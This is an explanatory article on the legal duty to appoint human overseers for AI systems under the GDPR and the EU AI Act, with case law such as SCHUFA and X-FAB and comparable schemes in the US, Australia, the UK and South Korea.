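# Naming a human to supervise AI systems in organisations and courts

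## Background: why the law asks for a human supervisor

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that an organisation assigns identified people to watch an AI system in use and gives them the power to disregard its output, reverse it or stop the system. European law has required some human involvement in certain automated decisions since the 1970s, first in France and later across the European Union (EU). The duty to assign a competent person to oversee the system is newer and comes from the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI systems.

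An ordinary case shows what a human supervisor is for. A benefits office buys software that scores every claimant's risk of fraud each night. Each morning, a caseworker receives the files with the highest scores and decides whether to suspend payment. One claimant scores high because the system has merged her records with those of someone else with the same name. The software company never sees her file. The caseworker sees her score and has forty more files to review. The head of the office sees monthly totals, which look normal. The claimant finds out when her payments stop, and the letter she receives may not mention a score. Unless the office has decided in advance who is responsible for noticing wrong scores, everyone involved can reasonably assume that someone else is.

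The Netherlands used a system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud. According to Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, it ended after six years because it discriminated by income and ethnicity.

### From a French statute to the AI Act

The legal history starts in France, where a news report revealed that the government planned to combine its records on citizens under a single identifier, in a project named SAFARI. The resulting scandal led to the data protection law of 1978, as Djeffal (2020) recounts in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. Unlike other early data protection statutes, such as those of Germany and the German state of Hesse, the French law had a rule on automated decisions. The rule covered courts from the first draft, the government's bill of August 1976, which provided that no judicial or administrative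 decision appraising human behaviour could be based solely on automated processing.

Parliament then extended the rule to private decisions and made it stricter for judges. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covers decisions that appraise someone's behaviour. An administrative or private decision of this kind may not be based solely (*seul*) on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality, and a court decision may not be based on such processing even in part. An official could therefore consult an automated profile as long as something else also supported the decision. Software that calculates interest on a debt falls outside the ban because it neither profiles a person nor appraises their behaviour.

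According to the parliamentary report behind the article, its drafters feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" (Djeffal's translation), above all where a decision involves interpreting the law. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States, but they accepted that human decisions are fallible too. They had few actual systems in mind and were legislating for a future they expected.

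In 1990, the European Commission's first proposal for a data protection directive copied only the half of the French wording about administrative and private decisions. The 1995 directive mentioned no particular decision-maker. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) called this a qualified right because it had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

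National laws continued to cover court decisions. Italy's 2003 data protection code prohibited judicial and administrative decisions based solely on an automated profile, but gave people only a qualified right to object to such decisions by private bodies. Morocco and Senegal copied the stricter French rule for judges. France kept that rule in April 2018, when parliament was adapting French law to the new EU regulation and a committee adopted Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which restates the 1978 sentence on court decisions with small changes in vocabulary. The rule is now in Article 47 of the French act, according to Barot's *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), a review from the research laboratory of the French data protection authority.

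That new regulation was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive. Its Article 22, which still applies in the EU, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own. The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles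 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions outright or only gives people a right that they must invoke. Levitina reads it as a general prohibition. This matters in practice because an organisation that thinks the rule applies only on request may count on nobody making one.

All these texts share a gap, because a rule about decisions based *solely* on automated processing does not obviously cover a human who takes part but relies too heavily on the computer. The Commission described this danger as early as 1992. Djeffal quotes its warning that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. During the GDPR negotiations, the European Parliament proposed to cover profiling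 based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and to require a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise kept only "solely".

Article 22 of the GDPR starts from the person affected, while the AI Act starts from the organisation using the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, those who use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty applies even if nobody has complained. The accompanying design rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

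That person may not achieve much. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the AI Act assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities, and that oversight may exist in name only where people monitor systems they do not understand. They also find that EU law uses three terms for human involvement without a common scheme. The AI Act uses *oversight* for supervising a running system, and the GDPR uses *intervention* for a backup when automation fails. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, uses *review* for qualified staff handling complaints about moderation decisions that software may have taken.

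### Who is who

The AI Act places most of its duties on two kinds of body, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. If the office had built the tool itself and run it under its own name, it would be both.

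Data protection law uses a separate term, *controller*, for the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The benefits office is a controller as well as a deployer. One organisation will often have both roles, but they come from different laws and carry different duties, and fulfilling one set of duties does not fulfil the other.

Two people inside the organisation matter most. The *designated overseer* is the identified person assigned to monitor an AI system in use, with the power to disregard, override or stop it. The *accountable owner* is the senior person who answers inside the organisation for the decision to use the system and for how it is run. Neither term appears in the legislation. The AI Act refers to natural persons assigned by the deployer to oversee the system, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

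*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The caseworker would show it if she saw two different dates of birth in the merged file and suspended the payment anyway. Article 14 of the Act names the bias. Under the text published by the European Commission, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers remain aware of the tendency, particularly where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Barot also describes the opposite failing, in which people reject a system's suggestions on principle, including the good ones.

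### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

People often use "human in the loop" for two different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them by the person's causal role in the decision. A human is *in* the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is *on* the loop when the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

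An office can tell whether its supervisor is a gate or a switch by asking what would happen if that person were off sick for a week with no replacement. The person is a gate if decisions would stop, and a switch if they would go on as before. A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate, however mechanically the person signs. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation levels treats the difference between the two as just one more increment. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, so silence, which blocks the decision at level five, lets it through.

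The classification depends on which process is being considered. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. Similarly, in the benefits office, the caseworker must approve every suspension of payments, but she has no such role in the nightly scoring, which sorts the entire caseload and determines whose files she sees. A fraudulent claim with a wrongly low score never reaches her. If an office reports that "a human approves every decision", that may be true of suspensions, but it leaves out the sorting.

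A person on the loop can stop a decision only before it takes effect. Someone who watches the system as it runs can do this, but someone who audits the logs every Friday can only improve later decisions. A reviewer who checks a day's decisions in one batch can still stop any of them if the office holds them back until the review is finished. A person on the loop may also set limits beforehand, such as a cap on daily suspensions, and revise them in light of the results.

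Baum and Laux argue that an overseer in the legal sense is always someone systematically prepared to monitor a system's operation and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A person who must click "approve" is part of the process, and clicking does not make that person an overseer. Baum and Laux conclude that well-run monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the human approval that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand.

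The warning about nominal approvers is sound, but the legal contrast is overstated. Baum and Laux propose a vocabulary and do not claim to explain the Act's terms, and Article 14 clearly provides for overseers where a human makes the decision. Levitina notes that the data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 already require meaningful human involvement, so merely clicking to approve would not satisfy them either.

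One person can hold both positions, and in a small office often will. Baum and Laux accept this but see a conflict, because someone who keeps a process moving all day loses the distance needed to judge it. They suggest that the organisation either have an independent person look at patterns across many cases or design the system to show the reviewer where her judgment departs from an independent benchmark. Courts face the same difficulty. A judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending is a gate, since no sentence follows without the judge. But the judge sees one defendant at a time, and a fault in the scoring tool may be visible only across several hundred cases.

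### Doing the oversight, answering for it and being liable

"Responsible" is a poor word in an AI policy because it can mean the person who does the checking, the manager who answers for the arrangement, or the body the law holds liable. In the benefits office these are different parties. The caseworker does the checking. The head of the office, as accountable owner, chose the software, set the threshold for a high score and decided that forty files a morning was manageable. If the caseworker missed the merged records because the screen showed her only a score, the fault lies mainly in choices she did not make.

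On legal liability, the GDPR requires the controller to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Levitina treats human reviewers as the controller's agents, not its equivalents, so she wants controllers to set standards for their reviewers and assess them. The AI Act similarly places the duty to assign oversight on the deployer. Naming a caseworker is a step in performing that duty and does not transfer it to her. Whatever her job description says, an office that appoints someone without the training or authority to intervene has not met the requirements of Article 26.

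How an organisation assigns blame also affects how people check the system's output. Barot observes that if people attribute responsibility for a decision to the algorithm, departing from its suggestion can seem risky to the human, who then has an incentive to accept it. A caseworker who expects trouble for releasing a payment that the system flagged, but none for suspending it, has a strong reason to follow the system.

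## Which AI systems need a designated overseer

Many AI systems need no designated overseer. An organisation can find the ones that do by asking four questions about each system it uses:

1. Is the system high-risk under the EU's AI Act?
2. Does it take, or in practice settle, a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person?
3. Does the law of another country where the organisation works require human oversight of it?
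4. Could it do serious harm before anyone noticed a mistake?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, the result is "yes, by law". All three are worth asking even after one yes, because they lead to different duties that start on different dates. If only the fourth answer is yes, the result is "yes, by policy", meaning that no law requires the organisation to appoint an overseer, but its own rules should. If all four answers are no, the result is "no".

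### High-risk systems under the AI Act

A system can be high-risk under either of two provisions of the Act. Article 6(1) concerns AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) concerns the uses listed in Annex III, and is the provision most offices will encounter.

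Annex III has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if it serves one of the specific uses listed there. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that this list is exhaustive. The uses include ranking job applicants, evaluating a person's creditworthiness, assessing eligibility for public benefits and assisting judicial authorities.

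Article 26(2) applies to all these systems and requires deployers to "assign human oversight to natural persons" equipped for the task, according to the text published by the European Commission.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Putting a human in the process does not change that purpose. The Commission therefore rejects the common argument that a system is not high-risk because a person takes the final decision. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it as a reason to classify a system as low-risk.

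A provider can still take a system out of the category under Article 6(3), if the system does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as a procedural task, but scoring or ranking them does not. A system does preparatory work if it gives a caseworker the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour, never qualifies for the exemption.

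The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, kept both duties but simplified registration. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. A deployer would do well to require a copy as a condition of purchase, because the exemption may rest on a description of use that does not match the deployer's own.

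The Commission issued the guidelines as a draft for consultation in May 2026. They are persuasive but not binding, because the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

### When the duty starts

No deployer has to comply with Article 26(2) yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

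As a further concession, the high-risk rules apply to systems that were on the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from when the provider first sold that type and model, so an employer that buys its own copy in 2028 could still benefit. However, few suppliers go years without changing their software, and the employer may not know which update counts as significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the design is.

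The postponement covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, although the 2026 amendment removed the stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of it. Neither obligation requires anyone to appoint an overseer. For decisions about individuals, the GDPR may already require human involvement.

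### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 22, applies whether or not a system appears in Annex III. It is easy to apply to software that refuses a loan by itself, but harder when the software only produces a score and a person or another company formally decides.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a credit score in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes it to lenders. The bank appears to make the decision, while SCHUFA only supplies information.

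The law firm TLT notes that SCHUFA's scoring easily met the requirement of automated processing, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. The Court held that it could when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court reached this conclusion partly because the German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this was a finding of fact. An identical score might therefore fall outside Article 22 if lenders gave it little weight.

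The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant that information, and the bank usually could not, because it did not calculate the score.

The ruling also addressed lawyers' dispute about the nature of Article 22. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, by the law firm Bristows, the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

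To apply SCHUFA to its own system, an organisation can take several hundred recent cases with a bad score and count how many led to a decision against the person. If nearly all did, it should assume that Article 22 may apply and examine what its reviewers actually do. The Court set no percentage. A high figure does not prove blind reliance, because careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate system most of the time.

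If Article 22 of the GDPR could apply, the organisation will usually need an identified person, either to handle requests for human intervention or to review cases closely enough that the decisions fall outside the article. If the organisation relies on a law that authorises the automated decision, it has to check whether that law's safeguards include a human reviewer.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to EU digital law that would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position on the data protection part of the package. The Council was then about to negotiate a final text with Parliament and the Commission,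 a process called trilogue, according to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until a new text takes effect, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

### Rules outside the EU

Other jurisdictions use different triggers. The four below are described as they stood at the end of 2025, and an organisation subject to any of them should check the current text.

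South Korea's AI Basic Act, effective from 22 January 2026, lists areas of use, as Annex III of the EU AI Act does. Operators of "high-impact" AI in these areas, which include hiring, loan screening and health care, must have people manage and supervise it.

California's privacy regulations cover technology used for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Having such a reviewer can therefore take a hiring tool out of the Californian rules, but it does not affect whether the tool is high-risk in the EU.

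Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to adopt minimum practices, including human oversight, for certain AI systems. It covers systems whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. This test is close to the idea behind SCHUFA, but it does not require that decision-makers follow the output in almost every case.

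Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. A human must make the final decision at the upper two levels. The directive also covers tools that only assist an official, so a department cannot avoid the questionnaire by describing its system as advisory.

An organisation that works in several of these places can save effort by recording the same facts about every system: what it is for, whom it affects, and how often people depart from its output. Those facts are most of what the organisation needs to decide whether a system requires a designated overseer under each regime.

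### A CV ranker, a meeting summariser and a fraud score

A tool that reads CVs and gives recruiters a list of the best candidates is high-risk, according to an example in the European Commission's guidance on employment. The Commission classes it this way even though recruiters can review and override the ranking, because the tool's scores are a primary input to the decision. Several related tools are exempt, such as software that schedules interviews, files CVs in a searchable database or checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.

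The law will require a designated overseer for the ranker from 2 December 2027, unless the concession for older systems applies. Article 22 may require a human decision-maker sooner. If 300 people apply and the recruiters only ever open the top 20 applications, the ranking has effectively rejected the other 280, and the reasoning in SCHUFA fits their position well.

For a meeting summariser that takes notes for a project team, the answer to all four questions is no. Its use is not listed in Annex III, it makes no decisions about people, and those who attended the meeting will notice most of its mistakes.

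The answer can change if the office uses the same tool for interviews with benefit claimants. The European Commission's *Essential Services* places such a summary within Annex III because it feeds into a decision on eligibility. It exempts the tool as a narrow procedural aid, provided that the case handler attends the interview and can check the summary. If the office later gives the summary to a colleague who was not there, that reason for the exemption no longer applies. Even while the exemption holds, a wrong summary could cost a claimant money, and the claimant may never see the summary, so the sensible answer here is "Yes, by policy".

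The fraud score in the benefits office is high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission's examples include a system that flags possible fraud in benefit applications for a human to investigate, because a flag exposes the application to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The exemptions in Article 6(3) do not apply, since predicting whether a claimant is dishonest is profiling.

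The Act's exemption for detecting financial fraud belongs to the entry on creditworthiness. It can cover a bank's tool for spotting forged payslips in loan applications, but the benefits entry contains no such exception. In a passage on insurance in its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets the Act's preamble as taking fraud detection out of the high-risk category in general. The supplier could quote that passage to claim an exemption, but a preamble cannot add an exception that the annex leaves out, and the Commission's own benefits example conflicts with that interpretation.

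Because the office is a public authority, it must comply by August 2030 even if its software is old and unchanged. Article 22 could apply today. If the caseworker suspends payment in almost every file with a high score, the score itself may legally count as the decision. The office would then need either a legal basis for automating the decision or a reviewer who does more than confirm the score.

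### General-purpose assistants and agents

A list of intended purposes suits software built for one job. The objection to using a narrow list to decide which systems need an overseer is that general-purpose assistants and AI agents could fall outside it while doing what it is meant to cover. A general-purpose assistant might both rank CVs and draft newsletters. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions with little or no human direction, might affect a job applicant through many small steps, none of which looks like a decision.

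Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of an AI assistant's intended purpose if the provider presents the assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The Commission would also assess an agent's linked components as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a supplier could not split a recruitment agent into search, summary and messaging modules and claim an exemption for each.

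Deployers can also change a system's status. If a provider has properly excluded recruitment from an assistant's uses, and an office sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the office may become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. It is less clear what happens when one recruiter pastes a few CVs into a chatbot without telling anyone. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain, which may settle that point.

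The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a full new law, if the Act's conditions are met. These updates will always lag behind how people use the tools. Article 22 of the GDPR covers some of the uses not yet listed, because it has no list of purposes and applies to an assistant whenever its output settles a significant decision about someone.

Neither law covers an agent that pays a company's invoices or tidies its customer records, because the agent makes no significant decisions about people and its purpose is not listed in Annex III. The fourth question covers systems like this, which could still send money to the wrong account or delete years of data. A workable internal rule is to name an overseer for any system that can spend money, change records or contact outsiders without someone approving each action, and to reconsider whether a system needs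 one whenever it gains a new permission.

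## Choosing the overseer and dividing the roles

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires human overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. It leaves open how many people an organisation should assign, how senior they should be and whether they must be employees.

### Picking the people

The number of overseers depends first on when the system runs, because someone must be able to act during all those hours. A hospital tool that ranks emergency patients around the clock needs cover for 168 hours a week. If each overseer works 35 hours, that takes five people, before allowing for leave or illness. The benefits office, where staff act on fraud scores only in the morning, could manage with one overseer and a deputy.

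An organisation may also need several overseers because no one person can see enough of the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes a five-stage hiring process. Software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and then human resources staff make the final decision. A recruiter at the last stage can judge the people on the shortlist but would struggle to notice that the first stage had misread the CV of someone left off it. The supplier may be unable to help if it built the software on another company's general-purpose model and lacks technical information about that model. An employer could therefore ask a recruiter to oversee individual applications and a data analyst to look for patterns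 in the rejections.

When a system has several overseers, it must be clear who is in charge at any moment, because two people who can both stop the system may each wait for the other to do it.

The organisation can assign the role to a named individual or to a post. A post such as "nurse in charge" survives resignations and shift changes, but it can also stay in the policy for months with nobody in it. Article 26 refers to natural persons, so assigning oversight to "the HR department" is not enough. Drawing on about a dozen readiness assessments, the consultant Abhishek Sharma reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Sharma would want to see the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them intervene and where they take problems they cannot solve. A practical compromise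 is to assign the role to a post and keep a dated list of its holders, down to the shift if necessary, so that anyone investigating a bad decision can find out who was on duty.

A front-line expert is usually a better overseer than a manager, who should be the accountable owner instead. In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker will notice two dates of birth in one file because she knows what a normal file looks like. Her manager can have the scoring switched off but seldom opens a file. Giving the caseworker more authority is much quicker than teaching the manager to read files well, which takes years. The main exception is harm that shows up only in totals across many files, which an analyst or manager is more likely to spot.

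The overseer needs real authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists common wrong assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a presentation to a network of European court specialists. Two of them are that human operators have the authority to decide and that they will have "fitting intentions". Levitina similarly wants organisations to set criteria for reviewers' moral character as well as their knowledge. An employer cannot easily test for character, but it can ask whether a candidate has ever contradicted a superior or delayed work over a doubtful case.

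The last choice is between an employee and a contractor. Article 26(2) does not require the overseer to be an employee, and a small clinic may only be able to get specialist cover at night through a contractor. But a contractor may lack access to the records needed to check an output, and may hesitate to stop a system that a paying client wants to keep running. Staff of the system's supplier have the further difficulty of judging their employer's product. The deployer keeps the legal duty whoever supplies the overseer. The contract should let the overseer stop the system without asking first, and forbid ending the contract over a stop made in good faith.

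### Why the data protection officer should not run the system

Many organisations already have a *data protection officer* (DPO), who looks like an obvious candidate for overseer. The DPO is an independent adviser who monitors a controller's compliance with data protection law but does not decide how the controller uses data. They know the law, have access to senior management and often took part in assessing the system before launch.

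Articles 38 and 39 of the GDPR show why the overseer and the data protection officer (DPO) should be different people. Under Article 39, the DPO advises the controller and its staff, including on the data protection impact assessments that controllers carry out before risky processing. The DPO also monitors compliance, including how the controller assigns responsibilities and trains staff, and deals with the supervisory authority. To protect the DPO's independence, Article 38 bars the controller from giving the DPO instructions about these tasks or dismissing the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interests.

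In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what counts as a conflict of interest. The case concerned a German employee who chaired his company's works council, the body that represents employees. In 2015, X-FAB and related companies also made him their DPO. They dismissed him from that role in December 2017, at the request of the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia, and he sued to keep it. X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both posts.

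The CJEU said that the GDPR allows a DPO to do other work, but not tasks that would involve "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO must review those objectives and methods independently. National courts have to decide each case on its facts, including the organisation's structure and internal policies, so the CJEU did not rule on whether a DPO could chair the works council. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the two roles were typically incompatible.

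The Court also ruled that member states may protect DPOs from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, for example by allowing dismissal only for just cause. But this protection may not force a controller to keep a DPO who has a conflict of interests.

An accountable owner decides what a system is for and how it runs, which is almost exactly what the Court described, so a DPO should not be the owner or hold any other post that involves such decisions. The law firm Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes?* gives chief operating officer and chief technology officer as common examples of such posts in Irish and multinational businesses.

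It is less certain that a DPO is barred from being the designated overseer, though the argument for allowing it is weak in practice. A controller could argue that *X-FAB* permits it because someone who rejects a wrong score in one file does not determine the objectives of the processing. But an overseer who changes how staff use the scores, or decides when the system should run, soon affects the methods of the processing. The DPO also has to check whether the organisation has assigned and trained its overseers properly, so a DPO who was also the overseer would be checking their own appointment and work. The Court held more generally that a DPO may not take on duties that could impair their functions as DPO, which rules out a role that requires this self-review.

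A DPO who stays out of daily operation can still monitor human oversight. Levitina suggests that DPOs can make sure controllers set quality requirements for human reviewers and examine how those reviewers work. If the DPO finds that overseers approve everything, they can report this directly to top management. A firm too small to separate the roles can hire an outside DPO under a service contract, which Article 37 of the GDPR allows. The protection against dismissal also covers contractors.

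### What four existing schemes ask of a named person

Several governments already require organisations to name people who answer for AI, but the roles differ. In the US, Australian and British schemes, the named people mostly answer for decisions about using AI, so they resemble accountable owners. The South Korean rule covers the people who supervise the system.

In US federal agencies, the senior official who oversees AI is the Chief AI Officer. Memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave every agency 60 days to appoint one. In the largest agencies, the officer must hold senior executive rank or its equivalent. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The officer is mainly responsible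 for processes, including keeping the agency's list of AI uses, deciding how to identify "high-impact" ones, monitoring their performance and arranging independent reviews.

Other officials answer for individual systems. The memorandum tells agencies to let trained officials accept the risk of an AI use "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to pick people accountable for the programme's outcome. For a high-impact system, an independent reviewer from the same agency who took no part in developing it comments on the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs.

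Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice, such as testing or human oversight, for a particular system, and they may not delegate that decision. They must explain in writing why following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. They must also report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and confirm it every year, and the agency normally publishes a summary.

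The same officer is supposed to promote AI. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Someone whose success depends on adoption has a reason to grant waivers, which is the kind of conflict the GDPR tries to prevent for DPOs. The written reasons and published summaries reduce this danger only if someone outside the agency reads them.

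Australia separates the person accountable for the policy from the person accountable for the system. The current rules, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), took effect on 15 December 2025 and cover most central government bodies. Each agency designates one or more *accountable officials*, who are responsible for carrying out the policy and must tell the Digital Transformation Agency when their agency decides to deploy a high-risk use. This notice lets the government see where the risks are and develop ways to reduce them, but it does not block the system.

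In the previous version of the rules, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* did not make these officials responsible for the AI uses themselves unless their agency chose to. An agency could therefore comply without making anyone responsible for a particular tool. The 2025 policy closed that gap by adding *accountable use case owners*, who assess a system's impact, monitor it regularly and repeat the assessment when necessary. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, agencies have 12 months, until 15 December 2026, to appoint owners for the uses the policy covers.

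Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each agency keeps a register of its AI systems, listing each system's purpose, risk rating, and owners' names and email addresses, and sends it to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The owner may change over the system's life, and agencies may split the role between, for example, a business team and a technology team. Owners may also delegate their tasks. Splitting and delegating the role suits large projects, but the register could end up with two names for one system and neither person doing the work. In a related criticism of Australia's arrangements, Social Cyber questions whether agencies can sustain enough focus and capability in such a broad role.

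British financial firms work under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which was introduced in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. According to the UK Government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), its purpose is to reduce harm by upholding individual accountability. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The regime has no separate AI post, so if a lending model treats customers unfairly, the senior manager responsible for lending may have to answer for it and can face personal sanctions. According to the law firm HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the standard is whether the manager can show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area.

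How much a manager must understand is in dispute. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that regulators were not doing enough about AI in finance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee wanted the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' treatment of customers, to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The guidance would explain what assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted this to include how far managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

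*AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, by the recruitment firm FD Capital, quotes David Geale, an FCA executive director, telling the committee that individuals are "on the hook" for AI harm. HCR Law reports the objection that holding managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand is too burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to have that understanding.

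The FCA has the better case on the principle, because the firm, not the customer, chose to use the system. Applying the principle is still difficult because, as FD Capital points out, a model may update every week and contain parts that the firm does not control. A manager cannot study every update, but can insist that someone competent does and that no update goes live without a check.

Parliament published the regulators' replies on 16 April 2026 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). In its reply, the FCA referred to its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the Senior Managers regime applies to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). That update predates the committee's request, so it does not replace the new guidance. The government is also reforming the whole regime, so a firm should check the current rules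 before copying another firm's arrangements.

South Korea goes furthest in making the supervisor's identity public. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, its AI Basic Act requires providers of high-impact AI to post the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise it, either at their premises or on their website. Providers must also publish the main points of their risk management plan and keep records of their safety measures for five years.

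The duty falls on companies that develop AI or use it to provide products and services. Those who only receive such a product or service count as "users" and are exempt. A company that is a deployer under EU law may therefore have no equivalent duty in Korea.

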